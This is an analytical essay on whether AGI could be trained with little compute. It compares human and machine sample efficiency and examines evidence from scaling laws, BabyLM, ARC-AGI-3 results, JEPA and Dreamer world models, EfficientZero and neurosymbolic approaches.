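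A chip modelled on the cerebellum is more relevant to the question, because it is claimed to save calculations. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that it solved problems with 10,000 times fewer calculations. The chip ignores routine signals and responds only to unexpected ones. In simulated tests on heartbeat recordings, it detected irregular heartbeats with 98 percent accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat and twice as fast as conventional AI systems.

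The saving is so large partly because heartbeats are repetitive, so a monitor that does almost nothing during normal ones can skip nearly all the work. Something similar may help explain how the brain manages with so few spikes. But the chip does one narrow job, and we can infer little from it about what training a general intelligence would require. A learner trying to master an unfamiliar subject encounters surprises all the time, so it could skip much less.

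## If people learn from little data, does it follow that machines could learn with little compute?

People also learn from far less data than LLMs do, which looks like separate evidence that today's methods are wasteful. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. A token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so these models were trained on 100,000 to 300,000 times as much language as a child hears. The gap is similar in games. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in less than a year, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaStar imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

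Needing less data saves compute only if the learner does no extra work on each piece of it. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It can learn anything simple from very little data, but only with infinite compute.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026, attributes most of the gap between how much data people and deep learning need to what people already know when they start a task, the size of the brain, and the extra computation the brain performs on each experience. The essay acknowledges that better algorithms exist, but predicts that most of them will save data by using more compute. On this view, training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming card can supply.

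### What people bring to a new task

A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. A fairer comparison is with an AI that has also learned a great deal beforehand. Such systems can pick up new things quickly. An LLM can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much earlier knowledge helps people play a new game. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and opens a door. They paid 120 people to finish each version, without telling them the goal. The original took 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, so players could no longer recognise a key or a spike, the average rose to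 4.3 minutes. Hiding the blocks among decoys raised it to 7.7 minutes. When the researchers removed all the main visual cues at once, people took 20 minutes and died 40 times instead of 3. Many gave up, and the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep others playing.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement-learning program on an easier game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Changing the pictures reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The players still knew a lot that the program didn't, for example that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. But no program of the time could finish the harder game, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the whole gap such knowledge explains.

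A commenter on the essay pointed to later work in which a program with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people. This supports the idea that knowledge matters more than the learning rule. However, the program was not a neural network, and its designers wrote the concepts in by hand. An AI that had to learn them itself would need data and compute.

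Children may acquire much of this knowledge through their senses, which the count of 100 million words ignores. By the essay's estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds up to age 12. If each token of text carries about 4 bits, the LLM's 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the LLM.

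Byrnes objected in the comments that people who are deafblind or were born blind are about as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He recalled, without checking, that vision makes up more than 99 percent of sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 percent. If so, a deafblind child receives at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, less than a tenth of the information in the LLM's text. The essay's author thinks the other senses might together provide as much data as vision, but even on that estimate, blind people lose about half their sensory data with no general loss of intelligence. The quantity of sensory data is therefore a poor explanation of human ability.

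Byrnes also thinks the driving example still holds in a fair comparison. Nobody can take an existing general-purpose learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have done this if it were possible, because it would be much easier than what they do now. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger system would need over 1,000 times more memory than Tesla's current onboard computer.

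### Can a larger model make up for less data?

Network size could explain part of the gap, because larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. The essay's author puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. The author suspects that the small size of the cars' networks is one of the main reasons they need billions of miles of driving data.

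The Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to calculate the exchange between size and data. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla that had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that one of the published formulas fitted them badly. Their corrected version is

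L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data.

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.0815 and the data penalty is 0.0752, which together make up 0.1567 of the total loss of 1.974. With a tenth of the data, the data penalty would rise by a factor of 10^0.3658, or 2.32, to 0.1746. That is more than the two original penalties combined, so even an infinitely large model, with no size penalty, would do worse than Chinchilla. According to the formula, a larger model can make up for a cut in Chinchilla's data of at most about sevenfold.

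The result depends heavily on where the developer starts and whether the model can read the same text more than once. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that reading text up to four times is nearly as good as having fresh text, but the benefit shrinks rapidly after about 40 readings. The fourth row of the table assumes that four readings are exactly as good as four times the data.

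| Starting model | Cut in data | Model size needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2-fold | 2.4 times larger | 1.2 times more |
| Same | 5-fold | 48 times larger | 9.6 times more |
| Same | 10-fold | No size is enough | – |
| Same | 10-fold, reading the text four times | 3.7 times larger | 1.5 times more |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 10-fold | 7.9 times larger | 0.8 times as much |

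Compute falls in the last row because the original model is trained on far more data than a model of its size can use well. Developers often do this on purpose because a small model takes little compute to run. The larger replacement would take a fifth less compute to train but nearly eight times as much to run.

These figures are rough, especially for the fivefold cut. That model would have 3.4 trillion parameters but train on only 280 billion tokens, less than a tenth of a token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when a model has so little data for its size, and they left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had unusually high losses. The real model might therefore have to be even larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original advice on balancing model size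 and data, but that advice concerns much more ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters.

A child's 100 million words are even further outside the range of the runs behind the formula, which trained transformers on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. If the formula held for so few words, no transformer of any size could get its loss below about 4.0 by reading them once. A loss of 4.0 is like guessing among 57 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. Brain size alone therefore could not explain how people learn language, at least if they learn as transformers do. A different paradigm might have different constants or follow a different formula altogether. Byrnes expects such a change, so the calculation gives a limit on what developers can gain by enlarging LLMs but not on what his proposed method could achieve.

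A very large network does not necessarily need much compute either. By the rule of thumb, a network with 150 trillion parameters that read a child's 100 million words once would use about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a frontier training run. Counting the child's sensory experience as another 40 trillion tokens would raise the total to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. To do that much computation in 12 years, a brain would have to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. If Carlsmith's range is right, the brain cannot be updating all its connections for every token's worth of experience, as a standard LLM does in training.

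### Does rehearsing an experience count as more data?

A learner can also get more from an experience by going over it again or imagining what would have happened if it had acted differently. AI systems such as Dreamer and EfficientZero do this with a learned model of their surroundings. The essay's author thinks the brain does something similar, and that an AI that did it across many subjects would need much more compute for each real experience.

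Byrnes thinks that comparisons between people and machines should count this rehearsal as experience. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest internally, Byrnes says he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person replaying yesterday's conversation is mostly not paying attention to anything new. Rehearsal therefore takes time away from fresh experience, and it cannot multiply a person's total experience the way a computer can multiply its training examples.

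His most important reply is that he expects AGI to need little compute mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, not because of sample efficiency. That estimate already includes rehearsal. If a brain performs 10²³ FLOP in thirty years, that total includes all its remembering, imagining and dreaming. The essay's argument about extra computation may be right about today's algorithms, but it gives no reason to raise the figure for the brain.

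The two also disagree about how different the brain's learning method is likely to be. Deep learning relies on backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and in which direction to change it. The brain almost certainly does something else. The essay's author doubts that copying it would help, because researchers have designed many biologically realistic alternatives and none has matched backpropagation on large models. These methods work around limits of living cells, such as slow and noisy signals, that graphics chips don't have. Byrnes expects a larger difference, for reasons beyond the learning rule. He points out that people keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

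### Training language models on less text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use less data, because new text was easy to get from the internet. Good text is now running short, and research on learning from less of it is a more direct test of how much compute such learning needs.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best language model they can on a child-sized amount of text. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Successful entrants generally used more compute. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), many of the best submissions in the first year used a lot of compute because they trained on the text many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found a strong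 relationship between training FLOP and average performance, although the best entries also changed the data, training objective and network design.

Even a model with 100 million parameters that read 100 million words 100 times would use only about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a frontier run. But nobody has come close to a frontier model's abilities with so little text. The second challenge had a track for models that learned from images as well as words, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines. If a child's other senses explain why so few words are enough, simply adding pictures did not reproduce the effect.

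Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, found a way for models to learn more from a fixed collection of text. Their method pairs related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then produces many new documents, and a second model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

In the smaller of two experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens. When these consisted of 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times, the model's average score on question-answering tests was 47.7 percent. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the score by 2.3 points, whereas using 200 billion unrepeated tokens of real text raised it by 5.5. The synthetic tokens therefore gave 42 percent of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. In the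 larger experiment, they gave 48 percent.

The models in each comparison used the same compute in their final training run, but the new method needed more compute overall. By the usual rule of thumb, writing the 75 billion tokens takes about an eighth as much compute as the final run. The researchers also had to find the related documents and train the model that did the writing, which started from a model they had already trained on the original text.

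In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to train language models. Before showing a model any text, they trained it on patterns from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Each sequence follows a different hidden rule, so the model has to work out the rule to predict what comes next. Training on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6 percent and let models learn up to 1.6 times faster. It worked better than a similar first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

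The models had between 400 million and 3 billion parameters and would normally train on roughly 8 billion to 60 billion tokens, so the extra stage of training on patterns adds at most about 2 percent. Even with that addition, a 1.6-fold gain in speed would save more than a third of the compute. The method therefore reduces both data and compute, but the saving is hundreds of times smaller than the thousandfold one that Byrnes predicts, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on small models.

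Investors are also funding companies to work on the problem. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that launched in early 2026, aims to train models that need far less data than today's. This could take more compute or less, since a model could train on a small collection of text many times or learn more from a single pass.

### Learning unfamiliar games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of how much experience an AI needs to master something new. ARC Prize, a foundation started by Chollet and Knoop, released it in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions a system takes on each level compared with a typical person seeing the game for the first time. A system that succeeds only by trying everything therefore scores badly.

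People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but R&D World reports that every leading AI model scored below 1 percent when the test launched. Scores were no better in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By December, AI systems had largely solved the test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
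| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. For the September result, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra with the memory tools used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

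Some of the improvement came from better use of existing models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without further training.

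Deep learning models can now learn some unfamiliar games from less experience than people need, at least after training on an enormous amount of other material. Unlike most real work, these games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

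Learning from little experience also took a lot of compute. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, enough to pay human players for nearly 1,500 attempts at the foundation's basic rate. At the 2025 price of compute used earlier, the same money would buy about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the 2 × 10²² FLOP that Byrnes's forecast allows for training an AGI, which is a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Astra's run probably used less than the money would buy, since OpenAI's prices also have to cover costs other than computation. A brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in one of the foundation's 90-minute test sessions, during which people attempted about nine games.

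The compute required may fall. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using open-source software that can run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes an earlier-round entry built on Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. That entrant saved inference compute but still depended on Google's large training run.

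## Do systems that learn a model of the world need less compute?

A person can master a game with little practice by learning how it works and then trying out moves mentally. An AI system can do something similar with a world model, which predicts the results of actions. LeCun and Byrnes both expect future AI to plan with a world model.

LeCun argues that a world model could save compute if it learned only what matters. A world model could also reduce the amount of real experience a system needs by letting it train on simulated experience, but this requires extra computation.

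### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

Suppose a model has to predict the next frame in a video of a ball rolling across a lawn. The ball's path is fairly predictable, but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. A model that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the grass. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on a talk at a 2026 computer-vision conference, LeCun considers predicting pixels the wrong problem.

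His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each frame into a list of numbers that summarises it and can leave out details such as the grass. It then predicts the next summary rather than the next frame.

The argument is weaker for text. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that language is already a compressed description of the world, so predicting words doesn't waste capacity in the same way. An LLM can also give every possible next word a probability, which is much harder to do for every possible next picture. So even if a JEPA learned from video with a thousandth of the compute, that wouldn't show that it could match an LLM with a similar reduction.

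In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues describe a small JEPA they built with LeCun. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each frame into 192 numbers. Its predictor, which has about 10 million parameters, takes those numbers and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the 192 numbers for the next frame.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It generates 300 random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to work out where each would lead, and measures how far each final summary is from the goal's summary. It keeps the best 30 sequences, generates 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this up to 30 times. Each sequence has five steps, so one plan can take 45,000 predictions. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that is roughly 10¹² FLOP, about what an LLM with 100 billion parameters uses to write five tokens.

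JEPAs have a problem that pixel-predicting models avoid. The encoder produces the very summaries that the predictor has to predict, so it can make the task trivial by giving every frame the same summary. The prediction error then falls to zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeWorldModel prevents it by minimising

prediction error + λ × collapse penalty

where λ is a constant, normally 0.1. To calculate the penalty, the program looks at a batch of summaries from 1,024 random directions and checks whether they follow a bell curve in each. Identical summaries would all fall on one point, which is nothing like a bell curve, so the penalty would be large.

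This also reduces the compute needed for research. An earlier JEPA called PLDM has six such constants to tune, and Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of them. LeWorldModel has only one constant that matters, and a handful of trials can find a good value for it.

### What LeWorldModel achieved

LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on one GPU. Even an H100 running at full speed for five hours would perform less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a five-millionth of the compute used in a frontier training run.

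The researchers trained a separate model for each of four simulated tasks. In Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for PLDM and 92 percent for DINO-WM, a larger model. LeWorldModel also did best at moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose, while DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. Both PLDM and DINO-WM did better than LeWorldModel on Two-Room, the simplest task, in which a dot has to go through a door. The researchers suspect that the collapse penalty works badly there because it spreads the summaries of a very simple scene over too many dimensions.

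LeWorldModel planned in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. This is little evidence that avoiding pixel prediction saves compute, because DINO-WM is also a JEPA and doesn't predict pixels either. DINO-WM is slower because it describes each frame with about 200 times as many tokens. Those tokens come from an encoder that other researchers had already trained on 124 million images. PLDM, which also uses short summaries of each frame, plans about as fast as LeWorldModel.

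Another experiment tested LeCun's argument more directly by making LeWorldModel learn to redraw each frame as well as predict the next summary. Its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 percent, so learning to redraw evidently did not help it plan. The researchers also showed the trained model videos in which an object suddenly jumped to a new place or changed colour. Its prediction error rose significantly after the jumps but not after the colour changes. Which details a model can safely ignore depends on its task. Ignoring colour is useful for pushing blocks, but a model driving a car would need to recognise the colour of a traffic light.

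### A larger JEPA on real robots

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta, is a better guide to what the method needs outside simple simulations. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of video, about 18 times as many hours as a child spends awake by age 12. The researchers hid parts of the video, and the model learned by predicting summaries of those parts.

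They estimated that training on long, sharp clips throughout would take one GPU about 60 years. They reduced this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years, by using short, blurry clips for most of the training and longer, sharper ones at the end. The GPU was Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the total was at most about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run, but up to three and a half times what Byrnes's forecast allows for training an entire AGI.

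V-JEPA 2 also benefited from scale. More video, a larger network, longer training and higher-resolution clips each improved its average accuracy on six recognition tests, and together they raised it from 84.2 to 88.2 percent.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on 62 hours of robot video. They used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In one of the laboratories, they also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model. The table also includes Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements instead of planning. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

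| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | – |

V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos each planned actions on a single RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's forecast. V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many possible actions in a fifteenth of the time. It took about 2 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.3 seconds for Cosmos, a 150-fold difference. Part of that difference is due to size, since Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, 23 times as many as V-JEPA 2's predictor.

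The difference in training compute was probably even larger. Nvidia trained the whole Cosmos family on 10,000 H100s over three months, which at full speed would come to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around 1,000 times V-JEPA 2's total. This is the best evidence for LeCun's view of video, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Cosmos total covers several models and Nvidia designed them to generate realistic video, which V-JEPA 2 cannot do. Assran and colleagues also believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so nobody had yet had much chance to improve it for that task.

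The robots needed a lot of help. To pick up a cup and place it somewhere, V-JEPA 2 needed separate pictures of the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and it switched between these goals on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked well.

### Longer plans and busier scenes

The system needed those intermediate pictures because JEPAs plan badly over long periods. Small errors in each prediction accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. LeWorldModel's tests avoided most of this difficulty because every goal was only 25 moves away.

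*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and trained it on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The model predicted the next five steps well and could guide Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. But when the goal was further away, it could not reliably get Mario over the first large obstacle, despite its accurate predictions.

LeWAM (Balestriero, 2026) learns to propose sensible actions as well as predict their results, so it doesn't have to search among random actions. Balestriero reports that it raised the success rate on long tasks from 10.9 percent for earlier JEPAs to 46.2 percent, and planned 32 times faster. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, the success rate rose from 28.6 to 89.7 percent.

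Complicated scenes are another difficulty, because a short summary may leave out something important. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a third JEPA on driving. Each was either accurate but slow, or fast but not good enough for planning. A new design with summaries of intermediate length ran 100 times faster than the slow models without planning noticeably worse. It could compare 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds and finished an average of 4 metres from a goal 20 metres away. Comparing 8,192 paths reduced the error to 2.8 metres but required calculating 32 times as many futures. The goals were also real camera images from later in the same drive, which a car on the road would not have.

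LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is betting that JEPAs will overcome these problems. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the choice to predict summaries but found current models brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July LeCun again called LLMs a dead end. At the 2025 compute price used earlier, AMI's funding would buy about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 frontier training runs. Salaries and other costs will take a large share, but AMI could still afford to train at a large scale if its method needed it.

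### Practising in imagination

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict its surroundings and then practises inside its own predictions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this method to train Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. The player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

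Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion parameters, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not interact with the real game until the final test. Unlike a JEPA, it learns to reconstruct its input images, and it can turn its predictions back into video. It first learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate the players and recognise success, and finally practised by trial and error in games it simulated.

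The researchers compared the finished system with simpler ones. The table shows how often each obtained an item in 1,000 hour-long games.

| System | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

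Dreamer 4 was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings, though it did so in just seven of 1,000 games. Learning to predict the video helped it more than starting from Gemma 3, a model that reads text and images and was trained with much more data and compute. This supports the case for world models. Imagined practice nearly doubled the success rate for the iron pickaxe but made little difference to the stone one.

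It took a lot of compute to train. By the usual rule of thumb, the part of the model that predicts the game would use about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to go through the recordings once, and training normally involves many passes. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, which have a peak speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In one set of experiments they trained each version for 48 hours, which on 256 chips at full speed would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, the same as Byrnes's figure for an AGI.

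Imagined experience also takes far more compute than the real game. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames a second on one H100, a data-centre chip, and *Minecraft* runs at 20. An hour of imagined play for one player therefore takes the chip nearly an hour, while an ordinary laptop can run the game itself. Generating many imagined games at once would be more efficient, but the real game would still need far less compute. The method makes most sense for robots, whose mistakes can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

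Dreamer 3, an earlier version, gives stronger evidence that world models can save compute. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced it, reports that every agent trained on *Minecraft* found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without any human examples. OpenAI's VPT had learned the same skill from 270,000 hours of web video and 194,000 hours of its own play. Dreamer 3 trained on a single GPU in less than three weeks, whereas VPT used hundreds of GPUs for more than a week, so Dreamer 3 probably needed at least a hundred times less compute.

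However, Dreamer 3 had an easier task. It received 64 × 64 pixel images and a list of what it was carrying, and it could make a tool with a single command instead of moving items with a mouse. Dreamer 4 used full controls and much sharper images, and its developers went from one GPU to hundreds of chips. Dreamer 3's design was efficient but hard to scale to more varied surroundings.

Dreamer 3 also complicates LeCun's argument about pixels. Learning to reconstruct images made LeWorldModel slightly worse, but Dreamer 3 relied mainly on it, rather than on learning to predict rewards. The researchers found this by stopping different parts of the training from shaping Dreamer 3's internal summaries.

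### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2 is one of the clearest examples of a system that replaces real experience with computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 26 Atari games, giving it about two hours of play to learn each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

A few very high scores pull up the average. In *Asterix*, the system scored 61,810 against the human's 8,503. It beat the human in 15 of the 26 games and did much worse in some of the others. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration, it scored about 100 and the human nearly 70,000. In *Freeway*, it scored zero.

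Like LeWorldModel, EfficientZero V2 predicts summaries rather than pictures. Before each move, it simulates 16 steps ahead. It also repeats this search on past situations, using its improved model to find better moves. Under the settings Wang and colleagues report, it revisits 256 stored situations for every new move, which adds about 4,000 simulated steps per real one. Two hours of real play therefore involve around 8,000 hours, or 11 months, of simulated play.

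So the system trains on far more imagined experience than the real experience it avoids needing. The total compute is still small by current standards, because the networks are small and summaries are much quicker to predict than pictures.

BBF, a system that doesn't plan ahead, made the same exchange by training a larger network more often on the same data. It reached an average of 2.25 on the same games. Its median was lower, at 0.92. Wang and colleagues point out that their system used fewer parameters than BBF and reused its data less. They also found large differences in efficiency among systems that do plan. On a set of simulated movement tasks, TD-MPC2 predicted 9,216 states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 got similar results with 32.

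### Large generative world models

The largest world models are using more compute. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate a huge variety of scenes that a user can move around in. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models of this type often needed many GPUs to run one scene in real time and still struggled with the precise physics of objects. Genie 3 let users only move the camera and press a single button to interact with things.

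A model can produce realistic pictures and still be inaccurate. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, inside imitations of *Minecraft* generated by several models. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in Oasis, a large model that often added a whole building after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

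Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argues that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*, a report on a talk in July 2026. But generative models can become much more efficient. Hafner and colleagues began with a standard design that produced 0.8 frames a second on one H100. They reduced the number of calculations per frame, simplified how the model uses earlier frames and changed what it learns to predict. The final version produced better video at 21.4 frames a second, 27 times the original rate. Comparing a JEPA with an unoptimised generative model can therefore exaggerate how much compute generating pixels requires.

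### Beyond games and robot arms

V-JEPA 2 has been the most successful of these systems on varied real-life footage. In one test, a model uses video of someone cooking to predict what they will do a second later. The top five predictions from V-JEPA 2's best version included the right action about 40 percent of the time. The smallest version, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7 percent. The previous best model, which was built around an LLM and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6 percent. This is a substantial reduction in size on a realistic task, although all the videos take place in kitchens, and accuracy falls when the model predicts further ahead.

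However, V-JEPA 2 needed an LLM to answer questions about videos. Assran and colleagues connected the two and got some of the best results for a system of about 8 billion parameters. The combined system relied on the LLM, and therefore on the compute used to train it, to understand questions and write answers.

None of these world models can write software, prove theorems or carry out research, so nobody can yet compare how much compute they and LLMs need for such work. It is also unclear what data a JEPA would learn from in these areas, since video contains many examples of falling objects but shows very little of why a proof works or why a company fails.

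LLMs can also build their own world models, such as the programs they wrote to plan their moves in ARC-AGI-3. Such programs take almost no compute to run, but only a model trained with a lot of compute can write them.

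## How much do neurosymbolic hybrids and very small reasoning models save?

Neurosymbolic hybrids use neural networks mainly for vision and movement, and leave much of the reasoning to explicit rules or programs, as did the LLMs that wrote programs to plan their moves in ARC-AGI-3. Very small reasoning models are tiny neural networks that run many times on each problem. Researchers have reported very large savings from both approaches, nearly all of them on puzzles, games and simple robot tasks.

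### Why a rule can be cheaper than a network

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. These rules fit in one sentence and apply to any number of discs. A network trained on examples may learn only the moves for three discs and need more examples to solve the puzzle with four.

Searching through symbols also takes little compute. Three discs have only 27 legal arrangements and four have 81, so a planning program can check them all almost instantly. A robot that sees the puzzle through two small cameras receives about 390,000 numbers per pair of pictures, and hardly any of them affect which disc it should move.

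But a person or a network has to turn the pictures into symbols. Searching also takes much more compute as a problem grows. With twenty discs, the puzzle has about 3.5 billion arrangements, and the shortest solution has more than a million moves. A person who understands the puzzle doesn't search, but follows a rule of moving the top 19 discs out of the way, moving the largest, and putting the 19 back on top. Discovering such a rule may take a lot of compute, even though using it takes very little.

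### Marcus's argument

Since the 1990s, Marcus has used an example to show how neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations. A network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which always end in 0. When it later receives an odd number, it gets the last digit wrong. A person would realise that the output always matches the input. Marcus concludes that an intelligent system needs variables, like the *x* in algebra, and operations that work whatever the variables stand for. He would keep neural networks for recognising patterns.

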